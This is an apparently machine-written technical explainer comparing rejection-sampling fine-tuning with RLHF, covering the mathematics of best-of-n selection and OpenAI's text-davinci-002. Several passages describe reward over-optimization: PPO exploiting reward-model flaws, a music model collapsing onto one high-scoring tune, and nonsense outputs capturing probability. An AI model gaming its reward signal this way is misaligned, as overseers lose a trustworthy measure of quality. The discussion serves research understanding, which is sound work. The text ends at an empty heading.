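# Fine-tuning a generative model on its own best outputs, compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

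## The two methods: fine-tuning on selected samples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A generative model is a program, usually a large neural network, that produces text, images or other data by random sampling. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing data, then train it further to make its outputs more useful to people. Two methods for this further training use judgments of the model's own outputs. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer draws several outputs for each prompt, keeps the best, and trains the same model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs score well with that network. RLHF is more complex, which raises the question of how much the added complexity improves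 the results.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of these, a definition that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, take as their starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ it reads:

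$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the answer's probability is their product, 0.02. The software draws one token at a time, so the same prompt can yield many answers, some good and some bad. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are, and a low temperature gives the most likely tokens an even larger share. Improving a model means moving probability from its bad outputs to its good ones.

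Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with examples. The developer collects a dataset $D$ of prompts with suitable outputs and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which means raising the probability of the examples. Probabilities sum to one, so other outputs must lose some. The same weights serve every prompt, so the change also spreads to prompts outside the dataset.

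Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the likelihood loss used in SFT does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. The quality of a model's answers can also improve while its loss on held-out examples gets worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after one pass through the data, but people rated the models higher after further passes, and the researchers trained for 16 passes.

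### Fine-tuning on selected samples

The SFT loss does not depend on who wrote the examples. They can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the very model in training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes the last option and adds a filter. One round of it has four steps:

1. Sample: for each prompt $x_i$, draw $n$ outputs $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n}$ from the current model.
2. Score: give each output a score $R(x_i, y_{i,j})$.
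3. Keep the best: for each prompt, retain the output with the highest score and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune: apply SFT to the retained pairs of prompt and output.

The developer can then repeat the steps with the improved model. Stopping after the third step and giving the user the best output is called best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model's weights.

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert traces the term "rejection sampling" to computational statistics, where it means drawing from a simple distribution and accepting or rejecting the draws to approximate a more complex one. He suggests generating 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0. The temperature matters because selection helps little when the outputs are nearly identical. In a variant of the third step, the developer pools the outputs from all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring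 ones overall. This raises the average score but favors easy prompts. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four outputs each, one prompt supplies two of the five retained outputs and another supplies none. If outputs are scored only as right or wrong, they can't be ranked by quality, and the developer can simply keep those that pass.

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is usually a larger model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning counts as self-distillation because the teacher and the student begin with the same weights. The teacher is the model plus the selection step, and it gets better outputs by sampling $n$ times and using a judge to choose among the samples. The student is the model alone, which is trained to produce, in a single sample, an output closer to those the teacher selects from $n$.

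The selection is what supplies the new information, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the developer skipped the scoring and fine-tuned on random samples from the model. The average direction of the first update would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the weights are. Apart from sampling noise, the model would have no reason to move. It follows that the fine-tuned model can be no better guided than the judge: if the judge prefers long or flattering answers, the training will make those more frequent.

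### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. Raters first compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine outputs at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These judgments are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed with one another no more often.

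In the second step the developer fits a reward model, a network $r$ that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

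Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is now the output that the rater chose. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by giving human-written summaries an average score of 0.

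Once trained, the reward model can score any number of outputs without further human work. But its scores are still predictions of what raters would choose, and it can learn the raters' shortcuts. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from the article. One explanation they offer is that some raters used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Some evidence suggests that reward models capture more than the quirks of particular raters. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters and tested them on others, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%.

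The third step is reinforcement learning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The average of the logarithm over the new model's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the new model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. For example, if the new model always gives the same answer, and the reference model gave that answer once in a thousand draws, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

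The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, which means it uses samples to estimate how changing the weights would change the average reward. PPO draws outputs from the current model, then raises the probability of those that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that earned less, with a limit on how far each update can go. A separate network, the value function, predicts the expected reward. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on samples from the current model and draws new ones as the model changes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws a whole dataset before training on it, so its samples gradually go out of date during each round. Shorter rounds reduce this difference.

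Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages varied outputs, which helps prevent mode collapse, where a model gives nearly the same output every time. It also keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. On very different outputs, the scores become unreliable, which can lead to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. A comparison by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that this second reason matters in practice. They trained one summarizer against a reward model trained only on judgments of the original model's outputs, and another against a reward model they kept updating with new human judgments. On summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the summarizer trained with the updated reward model 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, updating the reward model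 made little difference.

The penalty does not always keep PPO from exploiting the reward model. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes experiments that the writer Gwern ran from November 2019 to January 2020, using code released by Ziegler and colleagues to train a small model on folk tunes. Under PPO, the model repeatedly collapsed into producing highly repetitive tunes, usually just one, that received high scores from the reward model. Gwern had started with a weak penalty, but strengthening it only made the collapse sudden instead of gradual. After about 7,400 ratings, Gwern preferred the PPO-trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 blind comparisons with an ordinary fine-tuned model. Gwern worked alone with two graphics cards and suspected that there were too few ratings, so the experiments are better evidence of how PPO can fail than of how often it does.

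With more data and more careful raters, the results were much better. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. Raters also preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

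### Where the judgment comes from, and how training applies it

These experiments compare RLHF with untuned models or with SFT on human-written text. They do not test using the same reward model to filter samples and then fine-tuning on the ones it scored highest. RLHF combines two choices that a developer can make separately, but discussions of it often treat them as one.

The developer must choose how to judge the model's outputs and how to use those judgments in training. People can rate the outputs directly, a reward model can predict people's ratings, or, for some tasks, a verifier can check the outputs automatically, for example by comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running a program against a test. The developer can then filter the samples and fine-tune the model on those that remain, or use the scores in a policy gradient.

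| Source of the judgment | Filter and imitate | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings, used directly | Fine-tuning on the samples that people rated highest | Impractical at scale, since every training sample needs a rating |
| Learned reward model | Fine-tuning on the samples with the highest reward-model scores | RLHF |
| Verifier | Fine-tuning on the samples that pass the check | Reinforcement learning on the result of the check |

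Rejection-sampling fine-tuning fills the whole middle column of the table, while RLHF is a single cell. The top right cell, PPO trained directly on human ratings, is nearly empty because it would require too many ratings. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for two million samples but collected at most about 60,000 human labels for a task. Gwern rated about 200 samples an hour, and at that pace two million would take 10,000 hours. In practice, PPO on human preferences therefore needs a reward model. Filtering doesn't, because people need to rate only one batch of samples in each round.

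Lambert describes outcome reward models, networks that learn from labels of correct and incorrect answers to estimate whether a new answer is correct. Although they estimate correctness, they belong with the learned reward models because their estimates can be wrong in ways that a direct check of the answer would not be.

Both methods change the model's parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for sampled outputs, but they weight the samples differently. A filter gives each retained sample a weight of one and each discarded sample a weight of zero. A policy gradient weights each sample by how much better or worse it did than expected, so a bad sample can make similar outputs less likely rather than being ignored.

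The term RLHF is used in different ways. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, the paper on Meta's Llama 2 models, list rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO as the two main algorithms they used to explore RLHF. That is reasonable, since in their case both use the same human preferences through a reward model, but it makes the two methods awkward to compare in words. From here on, RLHF means training by policy gradient on the score of a learned reward model, and does not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, even when a reward model scores the samples.

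### Early history

The idea of a model that learns from a stronger version of itself came to language models from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration and tested it on Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. The expert is a slower tree search that uses those proposals to decide which lines of play to examine. The apprentice is trained to imitate the expert, the better apprentice makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. In their tests, search with a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one. They name two limits on progress in each round: the size of the gap between expert and apprentice, and how much of that gap the apprentice closes. Both limits also apply when the expert is a filter on $n$ samples. In 2019 Ziegler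 and colleagues applied human preferences to large pretrained language models, but with PPO in place of imitation. Gwern combined the two approaches in an account of the music experiments, proposing to drop the reinforcement-learning agent and improve the samples directly against the reward model. Where that was too slow, a developer could select new samples above a quality threshold and train on them by ordinary imitation, in "a sort of 'expert iteration'". By 2021 at least one commentator on GPT-3 had likened best-of sampling to self-distillation, because both improve a model's output using only the model. This is strictly true only when the model judges its own samples, since a human rater, a separate reward model or a verifier adds outside information.

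## What selecting the best of n samples does to a model's distribution

For any judge that scores outputs, elementary probability gives the distribution of the best of $n$ samples. This is the teacher's distribution, and also the student's if fine-tuning works perfectly, because the SFT loss on selected samples is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make this point in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, but in their experiments plain SFT on best-of-n samples was only marginally better than the starting model, which they attribute to inefficient use of the data. The formulas below therefore describe the target of training, which a real network may not reach.

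### The weight that each output receives

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives output $y$ before selection. Let $F(r(y))$ be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than $y$, so an output at the 90th percentile has $F = 0.9$. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and each output is so improbable that it almost never comes up twice.

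Best-of-n returns $y$ when one of the $n$ draws is $y$ and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Any of the $n$ draws can be the winner, so the new probability is

$$\pi_n(y) = n\,F(r(y))^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Selection multiplies each output's original probability by a weight that depends only on the output's rank. With $n=4$, the best output has a weight of 4, an output at the median has $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$, and one at the 10th percentile has 0.004. The weight passes 1 at about the 63rd percentile, so the top 37% of outputs gain probability and the rest lose it. With $n=16$, only the top 17% gain.

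The win rate over one sample from the old model follows from this formula. The rank $F$ of a random old output is spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the outputs lie in the bottom tenth, and so on. After selection, rank $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. An output at rank $u$ beats a fresh sample from the old model with probability $u$, which gives

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

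Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show without calculus how often the best of $n$ samples beats a single sample. If one side draws $n$ samples from the model and its opponent draws one, the best of all $n+1$ is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side holds it $n$ times out of $n+1$.

The KL divergence from the old model is the average logarithm of the weight over the new model's outputs:

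$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the integral equals $-1/n$.

A third quantity, the relative effective sample size, gives a sense of how much variety remains. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) computes it as one divided by the average of the squared weight under the old model. It equals $q$ for a rule that keeps a fraction $q$ of the outputs and weights them equally, and $(2n-1)/n^2$ for best-of-n.

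| $n$ | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share of the old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 44% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 12% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 3% |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 14 points to the win rate and 1.2 nats of KL divergence, while going from 16 to 64 adds 4 points and 1.3 nats. Still, no other method could achieve a much higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence. It weights outputs by $e^{cF}$, where the constant $c$ sets the divergence. Its win rate is always less than one percentage point above that of best-of-n, and the gap is largest at $n=2$.

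This near-optimality holds only when wins are judged by the same score used to select the samples. If that score doesn't match human preferences well, a 94% win rate by that score may not reflect what people prefer. The KL divergence doesn't determine the gain in human ratings either. Choi and colleagues note that two selection rules with the same divergence can produce different gains.

### When the same output can come up twice

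The formula for the KL divergence assumes that repeats never happen. Language models have a finite set of outputs of any given length, and for some prompts a few of those outputs have high probabilities. The exact probability is then

$$\pi_n(y) = F(r(y))^n - F^-(r(y))^n$$

where $F^-$ is the share of outputs that score strictly lower than $y$. The first term is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$, and the second is the chance that they all score lower. The difference is the chance that the best draw is $y$ itself.

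Beirami and colleagues proved that $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the KL divergence for the exact best-of-n distribution. Many earlier papers, including the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, had treated it as an equality. The bound can be far above the true value. If a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability, best-of-n gives the bad one with probability $1/2^n$. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most make the model always give the good answer. At $n=64$ the formula gives 3.17 nats, and it keeps growing with $n$.

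The formula's accuracy depends on how concentrated the model's outputs are. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 16 samples of long text in which no output has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.001 nats. The formula becomes loose when $n$ times the probability of the best output is well above 1, and the error then grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues tested several prompts on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, using the model's own likelihood as the score. For prompts with a narrow range of answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was loose at about 20 samples.

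Because of this error, a published curve that plots reward against the formula's value overstates how far selection moved the model, so the true trade-off is at least as good as the curve shows. The win rate formula is also an upper bound for discrete outputs, with ties counted as half a win. In the coin-flip example, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows, rather than the formula's 100%, because the old model also gives the good answer half the time.

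### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the good one 10% of the time, the middling one 60% and the bad one 30%. Beirami and colleagues use the same three probabilities in one of their examples.

Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only when all four draws are bad, which has probability $0.3^4 = 0.0081$. It returns the bad or middling answer when none of the four is good, which has probability $0.9^4 = 0.6561$. The middling answer therefore has probability $0.6561 - 0.0081 = 0.6480$, and the good one has the remaining 0.3439. With a perfect fit, the fine-tuned model gives each answer with these same probabilities.

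For a second round, the developer draws four samples from the new model. The chance that none is good is $0.6561^4 = 0.1853$, so the probability of the good answer rises to 81.5%.

The second round gives the same result as a single round of best-of-16 on the original model, and this holds in general. After one round, the share of outputs that score no higher than $y$ is $F^n$. Selecting again raises this to the power $n$, which gives $F^{n^2}$, and after $k$ rounds it is

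$$F^{\,n^k}$$

which is the distribution of best-of-$n^k$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, rely on this identity in a method for training a model to match its own best-of-n distribution. Repetition makes strong selection cheap. Three rounds of best-of-4 use 12 samples per prompt, while best-of-64 in a single round uses 64. A developer can also reach a level of selection at which over-optimization sets in without ever choosing a large $n$.

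The entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, measures how varied the answers are. It is zero when a model always gives the same answer, and $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, when three answers are equally likely.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent $n$ | Good | Middling | Bad | Entropy (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 34.4% | 64.8% | 0.8% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
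| 2 | 16 | 81.5% | 18.5% | under 0.001% | 0.48 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 64 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0.01 | 2.29 |

The first round mostly removes the bad answer, and the middling answer becomes slightly more likely. The good answer becomes the most likely only in the second round. The KL divergences are well below the formula's values of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats, and they cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the divergence of a model that always gives the good answer.

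Entropy can rise at first. If a model gave the good answer 10% of the time and the bad one 90%, a round of best-of-4 would raise the entropy from 0.33 to 0.64 nats by making the two answers more evenly likely. A second round would lower it to 0.48. A developer who measures diversity after only one round may therefore miss the loss that later rounds will cause.

### The limit on how far one round can reach

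No output can become more than $n$ times as likely in one round. To be the winner, an output must appear among the $n$ draws, and the chance that it appears at all is at most $n$ times its chance in a single draw:

$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

In the example, the good answer became 3.4 times as likely, out of a maximum of 4. After $k$ rounds, the maximum is $n^k$. Selection can make a rare ability common, but it can't add one that the original model lacks, because it only multiplies the probabilities of outputs, and an output with probability zero stays at zero.

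A similar limit applies to quantilizers, a design for cautious AI agents by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution of actions, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in that distribution.

In practice, selection also fails to reinforce very rare outputs. Ten rounds of best-of-4 raise the limit to about a million, which in theory is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer common. But a developer who draws four samples for each of 10,000 prompts gets only 40,000 outputs in the first round. A kind of answer with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt will probably not appear among them, so the first round cannot reinforce it.

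An imperfect fit can also exceed the limit. All prompts share the same weights, so training on the selected answers to one prompt can raise the probability of an answer to another by more than a factor of $n$. The formulas for a single prompt do not capture this effect.

### Outputs with equal scores

Selection preserves the relative odds of outputs with the same score. When several outputs tie for the best score and the developer picks one at random, the weight in Choi and colleagues' formula for ties depends only on the score, so equally scored outputs get the same weight. Suppose the good answer in the example has two wordings, one with a probability of 7% and the other with 3%. After one round they have 24.1% and 10.3%, still in a ratio of 7 to 3. With exact ties, even endless selection would leave the model with all of its top-scoring outputs, in their original proportions.

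This protection depends on the ties being exact, and a reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. If it scores the rarer wording higher by an amount too small for any reader to notice, one round of best-of-4 gives the rarer wording 11.5% and the more common one 22.9%, so little seems to have changed. But after three rounds the rarer wording has 85.8% and the more common one 14.1%, compared with 30% and 70% under an exact tie. A judge whose choices are noisy, as people's are, would separate the two more slowly.

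Even exact ties protect variety only if the developer has unlimited samples. A real training set is a finite draw, and the share of each wording in it varies by chance. The student learns the proportions in the training set, the next round samples from the student, and the chance errors accumulate. In population genetics, the model of this process is called Wright-Fisher drift: each generation is a random sample of the last, with no variant favored. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies it to models trained on model-written text. The expected share of a rare form stays the same from one generation to the next, but a form that happens not to appear in the sample can be lost for good. A form with share $p$ is missing from a sample of $M$ outputs with probability

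$$(1-p)^M$$

A form that makes up 1% of the model's outputs has a 37% chance of being missing from the training set when the developer keeps 100 outputs, and about a 0.004% chance when the developer keeps 1,000. A larger training set slows the loss but does not stop it. In discussing image models, *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) cites the standard result that one variant in a finite population eventually replaces all the others, even without selection.

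Neural networks do not copy their training data exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the ideal process and finds drift plus a measurable bias, which comes from the network's own tendencies and from training errors. A network also seldom assigns an output a probability of exactly zero, so a lost wording is more likely to become extremely rare than impossible. The difference between the two is small for a developer who draws a few samples per prompt.

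### Keeping every output that passes a check

A verifier that marks outputs only as right or wrong leads to a different calculation. Suppose the developer keeps every sample that passes and discards the rest. If a share $w$ of the model's outputs pass, the new distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{pass}}(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/w & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

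Redrawing until an output reaches a score threshold samples from the model's distribution conditioned on passing. If an output passes with probability $w$, each passing output becomes $1/w$ times as likely, so the relative odds among passing outputs don't change. Beirami and colleagues give the KL divergence from the original model as $\ln(1/w)$ and the win rate against it as $1 - w/2$.

In theory, every output passes the check after the first round of filtering, so $w = 1$ and later rounds change nothing. If the check in the three-answer example rejects only the bad answer, the first round gives 14.3% good and 85.7% middling. Ranking, by contrast, would keep shifting probability from the middling answer to the good one in later rounds.

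Repeating the process can still help in practice. With four samples per prompt and a 10% pass rate, about two in three prompts yield no passing output and add nothing to the training set. Training on the other prompts may raise the pass rate on these, and the next round can then use them.

Ranking gives a higher win rate than a threshold for the same amount of drift. A threshold that keeps the top half of outputs has a win rate of 75% at 0.69 nats of drift, while best-of-4 reaches 80% at 0.64 nats. Beirami and colleagues also found that ranking has the better trade-off between win rate and drift, but they consider the threshold more effective at raising the score for a given amount of computation.

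### The distribution that RLHF aims for

The RLHF objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, also has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

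The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible result of RLHF is therefore the old distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalized. Like selection, RLHF only reweights outputs the model can already produce, so an output with probability zero stays at zero.

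Best-of-n is a special case. Replace the reward by $\ln F(r(y))$ and set $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. The weight becomes

$$e^{(n-1)\ln F(r(y))} = F(r(y))^{\,n-1}$$

and since the average of $u^{n-1}$ over evenly spread ranks is $1/n$, normalizing multiplies it by $n$. The result is the best-of-n distribution. Sessa and colleagues derive this equivalence, with a correction for repeated outputs. The number of samples thus does the work of the KL penalty: $n=4$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$, and $n=64$ to $\beta = 1/63$.

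The logarithm makes this reward much more sensitive to rank among the worst outputs than among the best. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds 0.69 to the reward, as much as moving from the median to the best output, while moving from the 98th to the 99th adds 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n mainly teaches a model to avoid bad outputs, and they conjecture that this makes flaws in the reward model harder to exploit.

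With the raw score as the reward, the two methods rarely agree exactly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, when no two outputs tie, they coincide only if the scores have a maximum and the share of outputs scoring below a given level falls exponentially as that level drops. There is no particular reason for a reward model's scores to follow that pattern. If the reward is a sum over neighboring tokens, the two distributions converge, measured per token, as outputs get longer, but $n$ must grow exponentially with length. At a drift of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need about 22,000 samples.

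### Ranks and the size of the score

Selection uses only the order of the scores, while RLHF uses their size. If the bad, middling and good answers score 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum is 27.7% good, 61.1% middling and 11.2% bad. Raising the good answer's score to 5 makes the optimum 88.5% good. Best-of-4 gives 34.4% good answers in both cases, because the order has not changed.

Which behavior is better depends on whether the sizes of the reward differences are reliable. Suppose a flaw makes the reward model give a score of 20 to a nonsensical output that the generative model produces once in a million draws. At $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum gives that output more than 99% of the probability, while one round of best-of-4 gives it at most four in a million. PPO can only reinforce outputs that it samples, so it may take a long time to find such a flaw, but after that the objective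 does not stop it from moving nearly all the probability to that output. With selection, the upper limit on the output's probability rises by a factor of $n$ in every round.

For outputs of nearly equal quality, RLHF has the advantage. If the scores of two wordings differ by 0.01 points, the Bradley-Terry model implies that raters are almost evenly split between them, and at $\beta = 1$ the RLHF optimum changes their relative odds by only 1%. Selection favors the higher-scored wording as strongly as it would if the gap were large, and repeated rounds can remove the other.

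## OpenAI's text-davinci-002: fine-tuning on samples that people rated highest

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, its paid service for developers. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), explains RLHF at length, but a footnote adds that the deployed models came from a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI described this method ten months later, in an index of models for researchers. It called the method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", and had used it to train text-davinci-002. By then many people who had studied that model's odd behavior had attributed it to RLHF.

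### How FeedME works

FeedME is SFT on answers that people wrote and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The training step uses no reward model or policy gradient. OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. In *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale, which had supplied OpenAI with labelers, also says that text-davinci-002 was trained with SFT on demonstrations and highly scored samples, and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model.

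FeedME is self-distillation only in a loose sense. According to the index, the training samples were the best completions from all of OpenAI's models. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models, which are trained only to imitate a large body of text. The student, however, started from a base model, code-davinci-002. The teacher was therefore a group of older models plus the labelers, and people wrote some of the training text.

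Write $\mu(y)$ for the probability that this mix of older models gives output $y$, and $a(y)$ for the chance that a labeler rates it 7. The selected samples then follow

$$p(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,a(y)}{w}, \qquad w = \sum_y \mu(y)\,a(y)$$

where $w$ is the share of samples that earn the top rating. As with any pass-or-fail check, two outputs with the same chance of a 7 keep their relative odds, but those are the odds in the mix of older models. If the older models had narrow habits, the selected data would have them too, whatever the new base model was like.

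### The "random" number 97

In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, collected examples of text-davinci-002 repeatedly giving nearly the same output. In the best-known example, Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and looked at the probabilities for the next token. With the original GPT-3 base model, davinci, the probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely. Text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. In other versions of the request, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt described a roll of a fair die, the model favored the highest number. Yet when Janus presented the task as a session with a Python interpreter, the distribution was flatter than davinci's.

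Longer outputs were rigid too. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no one answer and that it was up to the individual to decide, assigning many of the tokens more than 99% probability. Janus rewrote parts of the reply and let the model continue, and it frequently came back to the same ending, once word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became varied. Janus concluded that the training had done more than lower the effective temperature. In another test, the model continued a story about a lawyer representing LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and its continuations repeatedly had the lawyer walk out soon after the story began.

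Some of these examples were less extreme than they looked. When a reader asked the model just the question about bugs, it began the evasive reply about 36% of the time and simply affirmed that bugs are real about half the time. When asked for a clear and concise answer, it gave a straightforward one more than 95% of the time.

Janus plausibly attributed the behavior to RLHF. OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, the InstructGPT paper described RLHF, and training that rewards outcomes might produce high confidence in one outcome. Janus then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, and published a correction. By then, Janus had discussed the behavior as an effect of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

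The correction left text-davinci-002's loss of variety and its frequent choice of 97 unexplained. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, suggested that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to its most likely answer. This is desirable for factual questions, because a model that puts the chance of a claim at 80% should always answer "probably", rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. The model could then also stick to one answer when asked for a random number, where doing so makes no sense. This could explain the general loss of variety but not the choice of 97, because text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers by likelihood seemed unrelated to the base model's.

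The top-rating filter alone also doesn't explain the model's preference for 97. Every integer in the range answers the request equally well, so labelers had no reason to rate one above another, and filtering on equal ratings doesn't change how likely each number is. The preference must have come from older models that already had it, from a small number of examples that happened to favor 97, or from training on other prompts. OpenAI did not publish the number of samples or which models they came from, so there is no way to tell which.

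### Comparison with the base model and the RLHF model

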